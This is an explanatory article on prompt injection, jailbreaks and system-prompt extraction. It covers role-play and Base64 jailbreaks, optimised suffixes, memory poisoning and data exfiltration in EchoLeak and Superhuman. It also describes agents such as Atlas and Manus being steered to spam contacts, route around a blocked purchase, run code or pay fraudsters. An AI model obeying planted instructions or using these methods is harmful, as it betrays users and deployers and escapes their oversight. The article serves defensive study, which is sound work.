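# Prompt injection, jailbreaks and system-prompt extraction in deployed AI models, and what a model's ancestry tells defenders

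## How a deployed model receives its instructions, and what its ancestry is

A large language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots and writing assistants, takes its instructions in ordinary language. The company that deploys one writes a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role, rules and tools. The model also reads text from other people, which attackers can exploit. A jailbreak makes the model ignore its rules, system-prompt extraction makes it disclose them, and prompt injection makes it carry out an instruction that a stranger has planted in a document.

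Security researchers disagree on whether developers can train this weakness out of models or have to build around it. They also disagree on how much a model's ancestry tells defenders. Most organisations adapt a language model that somebody else has published rather than train one from scratch. An attack that works on the published model may also work on the adapted one, so a defender who knows a model's ancestors might know which attacks to test first. How useful this is depends on what the adapted model inherits and on how text is processed before it reaches the model.

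### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are word fragments and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Chat models work the same way. The developer's software keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or, often, tool). A chat template, a formatting script that comes with the model, turns the list into one long string with markers where each message begins and ends. The template usually adds a last marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, a model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it, according to *Chat templates*, a documentation page from the model-hosting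 company Hugging Face.

Retrieved documents and tool results also reach the model as text. Many products first search a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and insert them beside it. An agent, a model that can call tools such as email or a browser, receives each tool's result as more text. The model therefore processes the developer's rules, the user's question and a web page by an unknown author as parts of a single sequence.

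Role markers are supposed to set the priority of the text they mark. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model should treat tool results as information, not as instructions. An operating system enforces this kind of ranking with code outside the requesting program, so a program without rights to a file cannot get it, however the request is worded. No such code enforces role markers. A role marker is a token that preceded certain kinds of text during training, and its influence on the model comes from that training. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in hosted models, compares the boundaries between the parties to such a service and finds that the one set by role markers has "no enforcement point in current models".

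*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence that the learned signal can be weak. The researchers trained small classifiers to identify a role from a model's internal activations, using identical passages inside different role markers so that only the markers differed. When they applied the classifiers to real conversations, text in the style of one role registered as that role even where the markers assigned it to another. The method needs access to activations, so outsiders cannot repeat it on closed models. The dispute over prevention centers on whether better training could make models give the markers more weight, or whether the confusion comes with the architecture.

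### A shop's support assistant

An imaginary online shop has a support assistant on its website. The assistant can search the shop's help pages and product reviews, look up an order, and issue refunds through a refund tool. The shop's developer has written a system prompt with the returns policy and one firm rule: refunds up to £50 go out automatically, and larger ones go to a member of staff.

When a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken, the software assembles the model's input from several sources. The developer writes the system prompt, and nobody else can edit it. The user message comes from the customer, or from anyone else who opens the chat window. The retrieved passages include help pages written by staff and reviews that any buyer can write. Most of the order record is the shop's own data, but it also has a free-text delivery note filled in by the buyer or the courier.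 A developer who decides to trust "our own database" therefore treats text from outsiders as if the shop had written it.

This can go wrong without an attacker. *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of weblog posts by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a question-answering demo that someone built on the documentation of one of his programs. The demo began to answer in the character of a gerbil because the search step had retrieved a passage from the release notes containing a sample instruction to play one, and the model followed it.

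### Three aims of attack

The useful way to separate the attacks is to ask what the attacker wants and whose rule gives way.

Prompt injection makes the model follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. In direct injection, the user types these instructions. For example, a customer might get the shop's assistant to pay £400 without involving a member of staff, which breaks the shop's rule. In indirect injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads. For example, a stranger might plant text in a kettle review that makes the assistant send another customer's address to an outsider while helping that customer. This harms both the customer and the shop, and the customer may not notice.

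A jailbreak makes the model produce something its safety training teaches it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. It does not involve the refund tool. The company that trained the model set the rule being broken, and that rule would apply even if the shop had written no system prompt.

System-prompt extraction recovers the hidden system prompt, either word for word or in substance. The attacker learns the £50 threshold, the names of the tools and whatever else the developer put there. This violates the developer's wish to keep the prompt confidential, and Zhou and colleagues note that developers increasingly treat these prompts as intellectual property. A competitor may want the text itself, while a fraudster wants it to help get the refund.

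According to Zhou and colleagues, jailbreak studies assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while injection studies assume a malicious third party and a benign user. A customer who persuades a model to exceed its refund limit fits neither description well. A single message can also serve two aims. Many chat products put part of their safety rules in the system prompt, as Willison points out, so an injection that overrides the prompt produces what looks like a jailbreak.

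Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a sentence submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. The name follows SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database executes part of a visitor's input as a command. Willison's post also showed the attack leaking a prompt, and its examples included a case from a public Twitter bot. Willison has since said that he named the attack but did not invent it. The company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 under the name "command injection".

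Researchers and practitioners have never agreed on how to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Willison uses "prompt injection" only when an application joins trusted and untrusted text, and he complained in 2024 that people use the term to mean jailbreaking. Ye and colleagues call an attack an injection if low-ranking text takes on the authority of a higher role, so they count a jailbreak that imitates a system prompt but not other jailbreaks. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, an author of the HackAPrompt paper, a study of a public prompt-hacking contest, withdrew his earlier definitions and explained that he had found no agreed ones when he wrote them. This confusion can hurt buyers, because a filter sold against injection but trained on jailbreaks may stop a request for napalm and let through an email that tells an assistant to forward the sales figures.

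### What an attack success rate measures

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, write it for N attack prompts as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ Judge(model's answer to prompt i),

where the judge returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves open how many tries each goal gets, and that choice can swamp everything else. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392 the result is about 98%.

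The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. On one Llama 2 chat model, a method that sampled 392 answers per request and kept the most promising scored 0.89, while a rival that sampled one answer scored 0.31, and the original study reported that the first was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a smaller Llama 2 model by sending it each plain request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers unusually random, and reached 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had scored 0.88 on that model, though under a slightly different judge. The number of tries matters to the shop because a fraudster can open the chat window as often as the shop allows.

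Judges make mistakes as well. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge marks as successes a share TPR of real successes and a share FPR of failures. The measured rate will then average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. It follows that the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The choice of requests can also make results misleading. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a question about tips for dating apps. Attacks on agents are often easier to score, because a log can show, for example, whether money left an account.

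An attack transfers when it was built for one model and also works on another. Tan and colleagues count a prompt as transferring if the judge rates it successful on both the source model, where the attacker built it, and the target model. They then divide by the total number of prompts. If 60 of 100 prompts work on the source and 45 of those also work on the target, the transfer rate is 45%, although 75% of the prompts that worked on the source also worked on the target. A low rate can therefore mean that the attack was weak on the source or that the target is resistant. Errors by the judge can affect the rate twice, since it scores each prompt on both models. A prompt that succeeds on the target once in a hundred attempts will usually be counted as not transferring if the study tries it only once.

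### Ancestry

A model's ancestry, or lineage, is the chain of earlier models its makers built it from. There are four main ways to build one model from another, and they differ in what passes to the new model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output.

| Method | Weights | Tokenizer | Chat template | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: further training on new data | All, as the starting point | Usually the same | Sometimes replaced | Persists where the new data do not overwrite it |
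| Merging: combining several models' weights | A mixture of the parents' | Usually one parent's | Usually one parent's | A blend, hard to foresee |
| Distillation: training a model to imitate another's outputs | None | The imitator's own | The imitator's own | What the imitated answers display |
| Compression: storing weights less precisely, or dropping some | All or most, approximately | The same | The same | Most of it, with some loss |

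The template column matters for attacks that depend on exact formatting. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are fine-tunes of the same base model, but Hugging Face shows that they mark the user's turn differently, and either model performs much worse with the wrong markers.

Developers often fine-tune a model by leaving the parent's weights unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of additional weights that works on top of them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which maps the models on Hugging Face, reports that most generative models there rely on adapters. Merging gives a model several parents. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which studies how to predict models' performance from their lineage, lists 143 models in the family of the base model Qwen2.5-7B and separates those with one parent from those that average the parameters of several.

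Real model families are lopsided. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 held 147 models over five generations. The base model had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations (compressed copies with less precise weights). Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. The links come from the models' metadata and cover fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations, but not distillation, so two models can share much of their behaviour without a recorded link. The study also measured family resemblance by comparing the models' descriptions (licences, languages, task labels), which doesn't show whether related models are vulnerable to the same attacks.

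The shop's assistant could have a family tree like this. A large company publishes a base model and fine-tunes it into a chat model. A hobbyist merges the chat model with another fine-tune of the same base. A software vendor fine-tunes the merged model on support conversations, many of them written by a bigger, closed model from a second company. The vendor then quantizes the result to run on cheaper hardware and sells it to the shop under its own brand. The assistant's weights descend from the first company's base model along two branches that meet in the merge. Through distillation, the assistant also picks up traits of the second company's model, although the two share no weights.

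A model's brand name does not show its ancestry. A provider family, meaning the models that one company releases, differs from a line of descent. The assistant descends directly from the first company's model but carries the vendor's name. The first company may also sell a small model that shares the ancestor's name but was trained from scratch with another tokenizer, so its weights are unrelated. Models from one company may still resemble each other because the same staff trained them on similar data with similar safety methods. An attack that works across a company's models could reflect either those similarities or shared descent, and a study that sorts models by company cannot separate the two.

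*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses "name-based proxies" to assign Hugging Face models to families, and recorded parent–child links to follow changes from one generation to the next. Names are a sensible shortcut for nearly two million entries because every entry has one. A team defending one model needs that model's actual chain of ancestry, but may be unable to get it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a team renting a model through a reseller needs additional mechanisms to check which model is answering its customers.

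## How injection and jailbreak attacks work

An attack that works on one model will work on another only if the same weakness is present. Some attacks exploit behaviors that nearly every chat model has, and a few depend on the exact weights of one model. Others depend mostly on the software around the model, which stays the same when the model changes. Attackers often combine several classes of attack in one message.

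### Overriding the developer's rules

In a direct override, the user types an instruction that contradicts the system prompt, and the model follows it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, credits Perez and Ribeiro with identifying two main types in 2022. These are goal hijacking, in which the attacker gives the model a different task, and prompt leaking, which is another name for system-prompt extraction.

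Role markers influence a model only through what it learned in training, so an attacker can make the new instruction look like a message from the developer, or present the developer's task as finished. At the online shop, a customer might claim to be a staff member testing the refund tool. The model cannot check this, so its answer depends on how well the claim fits the rest of the text.

An attacker can cause a victim's account to send a prompt that the attacker wrote. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the security firm Zenity found that a ChatGPT page would take a prompt from a link's URL, place it in the message box and submit it automatically. A victim who clicked such a link in an ordinary-looking email sent the attacker's instructions from their own account. The model received them as a user message, so training it to respect role markers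 more strictly would not have helped.

### Text planted in what the model reads

In indirect injection, the attacker puts text where the product will later fetch it, without needing access to the chat window. Reddy and Gujral cite a 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its system rules.

Any channel that accepts text from strangers can carry injected instructions. The author of a web page can put them off-screen or in metadata, where human visitors don't see them but the model does. An assistant that searches an inbox may read an email the recipient never opened, and a shared file can reach the model the same way once a product indexes it. A model that accepts images can also read instructions written in a picture.

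Tool results, such as an order record with the shop's delivery notes, can also carry instructions. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, by the security company Trend Micro, demonstrates an attack in which an agent read text planted in a database record. The attack encrypted every entry in the email column of the customer table, and only the attacker could decrypt them. Without an agent, the same text would have done nothing. Trend Micro adds that agents can expose old, known bugs in back-end software that attackers previously had no practical way to reach.

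An agent built into a browser can also act in accounts its user is logged in to. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a demonstration that Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The researchers asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. The page contained hidden instructions to open the user's WhatsApp session and send every contact an invitation to sign up too. The researchers got past the safety filters, which were built for threats in English. They also mixed their instructions with the user's real request and told the agent it was in a test environment with fake users.

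WhatsApp had no flaw. Browsers normally prevent one website from interfering with another, but this protection does little when an agent moves between sites with the user's permissions. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from buying a tablet on Amazon, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, which completed the purchase. OpenAI received the findings in January 2026 and said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections.

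### Role-play, encodings and the 2023 explanation of jailbreaks

A jailbreak has to get past the model's refusal training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why this training fails, and researchers still use its terms for them.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make safety conflict with the other two aims. For example, an attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. This request looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. In the texts it learned from, a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so the model continues with the harmful answer. The method worked on GPT-4 for 22% of 32 harmful requests. When a plain greeting replaced the agreement, the rate fell to 6%,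 which suggests that the choice of opening accounted for much of the effect.

Role-play exploits the same conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The attacker gives detailed instructions for playing a character with no scruples. Other framings present the request as teaching material or research. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists these as ways to strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful and so weaken its safety constraints.

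The second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the first stage of training, covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities that safety training did not cover. For example, large models learn during pretraining to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their safety training probably contains no Base64 requests to refuse. When Wei and colleagues encoded both the request and the answer, the attack succeeded on GPT-4 for 34% of the requests, compared with 9% when they encoded only the request. Ciphers, substitute words and translation into other languages exploit the same gap.

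The researchers compared three models on the same 32 requests and labelled the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

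OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responded similarly to role-play attacks. Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role-play, and Claude refused even a harmless question posed as role-play. On Base64 attacks, GPT-4 resembled Claude, because GPT-3.5 could not follow the encoded requests and 91% of its results were unclear. Knowing which company made each model would have helped a defender predict the role-play results but not the Base64 results, which depended on whether each model could read the encoding.

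In the last row, the attacker gets 28 different tries at each request, so that rate should not be compared with the rate for a single attack. Even with one try, a prompt that combined several of the simple methods succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On 317 further requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, it succeeded on 93% and 87%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* uses the second failure mode to explain why combinations work: a model may withstand each technique alone, but a combination takes the input further from anything in its safety training.

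Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. OpenAI based GPT-4 on InstructGPT, whose training objective rewards good answers but also penalises drift from the original model and poor prediction of ordinary text. Safety therefore competes with other aims even during safety training. Larger models also gain new abilities, and safety training has to cover each one. The Base64 attack, for example, required a model as capable as GPT-4.

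This explanation has remained useful for classifying attacks, but the evidence that it identifies their causes is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the closed models or their training data, so they inferred the causes from which prompts worked. The two causes can also be hard to separate, since an elaborate role-play creates a conflict of aims and may also be unlike anything in the safety data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies the same explanation to models that accept images.

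### Pressure over several turns

An attacker can also spread a request over a conversation, starting with a harmless subject and moving towards the forbidden one in small steps. Each answer becomes part of the text the model continues from. If the model has already given half an explanation, the most probable continuation is the other half, much as a reply that opens with a phrase of agreement is likely to continue by complying. A filter that checks each message separately may find nothing to block.

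Wei and colleagues left open how effective such attacks are. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, report a short example with Claude 2. They first had the model play a word game that renamed the key terms of a harmful request, then made the request using the new names. Combined with a string of computer-generated text, this got an answer. They describe the success as anecdotal and don't report a success rate.

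### Text that a program finds by search

The computer-generated string was the main subject of their paper. A search program adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. It then changes the suffix bit by bit to make an agreeing answer more likely. In mathematical terms, it looks for the suffix with the lowest value of

loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the opening. The attack exploits the same tendency as the cheerful phrase in Wei and colleagues' example, but a program does the writing. It uses the model's weights to estimate which changes are promising, so the attacker needs an open model to work on. Parts of the resulting suffixes read like garbled instructions and other parts like nonsense. Images give this kind of search even more room, since text allows only whole tokens to change.

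A single suffix can work on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one on 25 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an open model, and it worked on 98 of 100 new requests. The same method worked on 84 of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, another open model.

They then tried suffixes built on open models against closed ones, using 388 new requests and counting a success if any of four suffixes worked (three short ones and a long one that joined them). The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, although the paper's overview of results gives 87.9% and 53.6% for the two GPT models. The best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the harmful requests alone. The researchers warned the companies before publication, and the companies have since replaced these models, so the figures describe the defences of 2023.

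The result was surprising because the program had fitted the suffixes to particular open models, and some of the targets divided text into different tokens. Zou and colleagues suggested that a form of ancestry might explain part of it. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5. Research on image models had already found that attacks often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by distilling other models, such as Claude and GPT-4, and seeing whether attacks built on the copies worked better on the originals.

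The researchers' own data are consistent with other explanations. Claude's chat website appeared to filter messages before the model saw them, which may have lowered the attack's success rate. Among the suffixes compared, those built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success, but that average covers several targets and does not show whether Claude itself was more vulnerable to them. Transfer also varied with the length of the search, improving during the first half of a run and then declining, although the suffix continued to fit the source models slightly better.

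### Instructions that outlast the conversation

Many agents save notes, such as a user's preferences, and load them into later conversations. If planted text gets an agent to save an instruction as a note, the agent can load that instruction long after the web page or email that carried it is gone. The instruction then appears among the user's own preferences, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory among the methods that four research teams used to break agents within ten days in July 2026. If the shop's assistant kept one memory for all customers, a single planted kettle review could affect customers shopping for other products.

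Instructions can also persist without a memory feature. In Zenity's ChatGPT demonstration, one click on the tampered link could create an agent that took new instructions from the attacker every five minutes and could keep working after the victim closed the page. The attack worked only if the victim had access to ChatGPT's Workspace Agents and had authorised at least one outside service, such as Outlook or Google Drive.

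### From planted text to consequence

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

The attack began when an outsider emailed an employee. The email gave instructions as if to the employee and never mentioned an AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. The email was long and covered many office topics, so Copilot's search was likely to retrieve part of it for many questions. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of these topics, the planted text directed the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the web address of an image.

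The remaining obstacles were in ordinary web software. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in an alternative notation. The employee's browser loaded images automatically, so it would send the image address, including the data in it, without a click. A security rule limited images to approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data could reach the attacker's server through it. The email also told the model not to mention it, so the employee saw no sign that the email was involved.

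Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft received the report in January 2025 and fully fixed the flaw in May, and that the flaw was made public on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak was therefore a researchers' demonstration on a live product, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data. The discoverers' accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's page says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email.

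Changing the model alone would not have closed the route through Teams, and an attack on another product using the same model would have needed a different channel for sending data out. Willison (2025) had already found similar leaks in a dozen products. He traces them to a combination of private data, text from untrusted sources and a channel to the outside. Ravia claims a first only in a narrower sense, saying that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or severely restricted what the attacker could take. In January 2026, Willison (2026) described the same pattern in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. An untrusted email made it send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form, because the product allowed images from the Google domain that hosts such forms. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

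In the Manus case, the planted text caused the agent to run code. Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests by the security company Salt Labs. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus warned the user about it, but the researchers noticed that the agent had started to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism interrupted. They then disguised a short program using an unusual obfuscation method. Manus ran the program on its server in the process of decoding the text, and warned the user only afterwards.

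The program was a harmless test statement. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. As in the Base64 jailbreak, the agent could decode something that its safeguards did not recognise in time, but the damage depended on a code runner, which a plain chatbot does not have. An earlier demonstration, in Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, used planted text to make Manus open its programming environment to the internet and send the attacker the password. The tool that opened the connection did not require human approval.

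Criminals have also planted instructions on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. Both manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages, and hid text from human readers. One site posed as the documentation of a programming library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and guided them through a payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the genuine DeBank site.

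Zscaler tested the pages in an isolated environment, running its own agent with 26 language models. Four models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. On the fake DeBank site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rated the page as legitimate, but neither did so when Zscaler also supplied the real site for comparison. The pages were real attempts at fraud, but the payments in these tests were Zscaler's own, and Mascellino reports no victim whose agent paid. The page and the agent stayed the same while the model changed, so the payment test gives some evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show whether the four models that paid had a common ancestor.

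### What each class depends on

To predict whether an attack will transfer, a defender has to consider the model separately from the product around it. The last column of the table covers only the model. An attack that depends little on the model may still fail on a product that lacks the tool or outgoing channel the attack needs.

| Class | Who supplies the text | What it exploits | Does it depend on one model's details? |
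|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | The user, or a stranger through a tampered link | The weak, learned ranking of roles | Partly: the weakness is general, but models differ in how firmly they hold to the system prompt |
| Indirect injection | Anyone who can write to a page, email, file, image or record that the model reads | The same weak ranking, together with the product's tools and outgoing channels | Partly: 4 of 26 models paid on the same page |
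| Role-play and framing | Usually the user | Competing objectives | Strongly on safety training: one prompt scored 75% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude v1.3 |
| Encodings and uncommon languages | The user, or the author of planted text | Mismatched generalisation, and filters with narrow coverage | Yes, on ability: the model must be able to read the disguise |
| Gradual multi-turn pressure | The user | The influence of earlier answers on the next one | Uncertain: the 2023 studies did not measure it |
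| Automatically optimised text | An attacker with access to an open model | Token patterns that make agreement more probable | Yes, in how the attacker builds it, yet some suffixes worked on unrelated models |
| Persistent instructions | A stranger, often only once | Saved notes or agents that the product treats as the user's own | Less than on the product, which decides what to save and reload |

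## Extraction of system prompts, and whether they can be kept secret

An attacker who asks the shop's assistant for its system prompt may get a made-up one, whereas a fraudster who tricks it into paying £400 can see the money arrive. Because a language model can easily invent a plausible system prompt, the attacker has to extract candidate texts and then work out which to believe.

### Asking, searching and reconstructing

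The simplest way to extract a system prompt is to ask the model to repeat the text that came before the conversation. An attacker can also disguise the request as a harmless task, such as translation. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, wrote five requests and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They tested 11 models on system prompts from three collections. The attack recovered at least 90% of the text for 68% of the prompts on Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, 86% on GPT-4 and 95% on Llama-2-chat-70B. Attacking GPT-4 cost less than a dollar per prompt.

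Llama-2-chat and GPT-4 both use role markers, but these did not stop their prompts from leaking. Safety training doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) found safety-trained models highly vulnerable, and suggested that the mechanism models use to look back at earlier text makes it easy for them to copy the prompt into the answer.

The second route is automated search. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, used a program similar to the one that finds jailbreak suffixes. It works on an open model with a set of sample system prompts, and looks for the request with the lowest value of

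loss = −Σ (1/n) log p(sample prompt | sample prompt + request),

where the sum covers all the samples and n is the length of each in tokens. The program aims first for the opening of each sample and then for longer stretches, since a model that has started to recite a text tends to continue. Hui and colleagues tested the resulting requests on 50 applications on Poe, a platform for chatbots, choosing applications with public prompts so that they could check the answers. They recovered 68% of the prompts exactly, compared with 20% for the better of two sets of handwritten requests.

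An agent can also carry out the extraction. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent choose among 28 fixed techniques according to what had worked on the target so far. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, the agent's best answer had a similarity of 0.89 to the original, compared with 0.80 for a plain request without any of the techniques.

The remaining route, reconstruction, needs no suspicious request. An attacker using output2prompt, a method tested in *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024), asks ordinary questions, such as what the assistant can help with. A separate model then infers a likely system prompt from the answers.

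This method gets past filters that look for copied text because the answers need not contain any. The shop's assistant has to tell customers that a member of staff handles large refunds, and it can do so without repeating a sentence of its prompt. The attacker combines the answers on another computer, where the shop has no filter. Screening incoming messages doesn't help much either, since honest customers ask the same questions.

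### Scoring a recovered prompt

The strictest measure of extraction is an exact match between the extracted text and the true prompt. Researchers also measure overlap, often as the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, divided by the length of the true prompt. On Llama-2-chat-13B, Zhang and colleagues recovered every sentence exactly for 52% of prompts, but reached 90% overlap for 92%.

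A text can also score high on overlap when it means the opposite of the real prompt. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise coming events. A version telling the agent to refuse each of these tasks scored 84 out of 100 on a common overlap measure, while a paraphrase that kept the right task scored 27.

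Researchers compare the meaning of two texts by converting each into a list of numbers and calculating how closely the lists point in the same direction (cosine similarity). These scores need a baseline. When Jiang and colleagues applied output2prompt to a Llama model, the reconstructed prompts scored 90.9 on a scale from −100 to 100. When they removed the system prompt, the reconstructions still scored 83.0, so most of the apparent success came from what such prompts have in common.

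A competitor may care only whether the recovered prompt works like the original, so Li and colleagues test both on the same questions and compare the answers or, for an agent, the actions. They also count how many key terms, such as tool names and restrictions, the attacker recovered.

A real attacker can't compare an extracted prompt with the original, but can check whether different requests produce the same text. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to use this agreement to estimate how much of the true prompt each extracted text contained. When its confidence was at least 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time on most of the models for which they report precision, and 80% of the time on Alpaca-7B.

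Agreement between extracted prompts is weaker evidence when nobody knows the true prompt. Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 commercial models they tested, but they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different techniques gave sufficiently similar answers. About 68% of the recovered prompts contained only a basic identity and general guidelines. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of them never gave the right one, so consistent answers can still be false. Success on all 41 models therefore shows only that each one described its instructions consistently. The comparison with Grok's system prompt is firmer evidence because its developer, xAI, had published the prompt. The extracted version had a similarity of 0.89 to the published one.

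### Longer prompts and agents

Many of the prompts in the early studies were short role descriptions. Li and colleagues tested a GPT-4o chatbot with 150 system prompts, ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. An existing attack recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured. It recovered even less when the attacker could see only the final answer, not the model's reasoning or tool calls.

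Their own method recovers a prompt section by section, using each recovered part to guide the next request. On the chatbot, it recovered 31% of the key terms on average, compared with 20% for the best rival. They also tested six agents that operate phones, web browsers or desktop computers, placing the requests on web pages for the agents to read. The share of key terms recovered ranged from 4% on SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions, to 77% on MobileAgent. Similarity of meaning was high on both, at 78 and 82 out of 100, which again shows that this measure is a poor guide to how much of a prompt's working parts were recovered.

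When Li and colleagues added an instruction not to disclose the prompt, the share of key terms these attacks recovered from the chatbot fell from 50% to 15%, and similarity fell from 81 to 73. They had not designed any of the attacks to defeat a defence, so the result doesn't show how well the instruction would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Instructions and filters

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared three defences. The first added an instruction not to reveal the prompt, the second placed such instructions before and after the prompt, and the third used a filter to replace any answer containing the prompt or a long enough piece of it. They tried three kinds of request on five models, with prompts from three public collections, and counted an extraction as successful if the cosine similarity was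 at least 0.9. Each range below covers the nine combinations of request and collection.

| Model | No defence | One instruction | Instructions before and after | Filter on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 67.3–99.0% | 0–16.5% | 0–5.0% | 0–32.3% |
| Falcon-3 | 53.5–95.2% | 1.4–78.7% | 0–6.0% | 0.5–7.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 68.0–89.4% | 64.6–74.5% | 19.2–68.0% | 0–20.9% |
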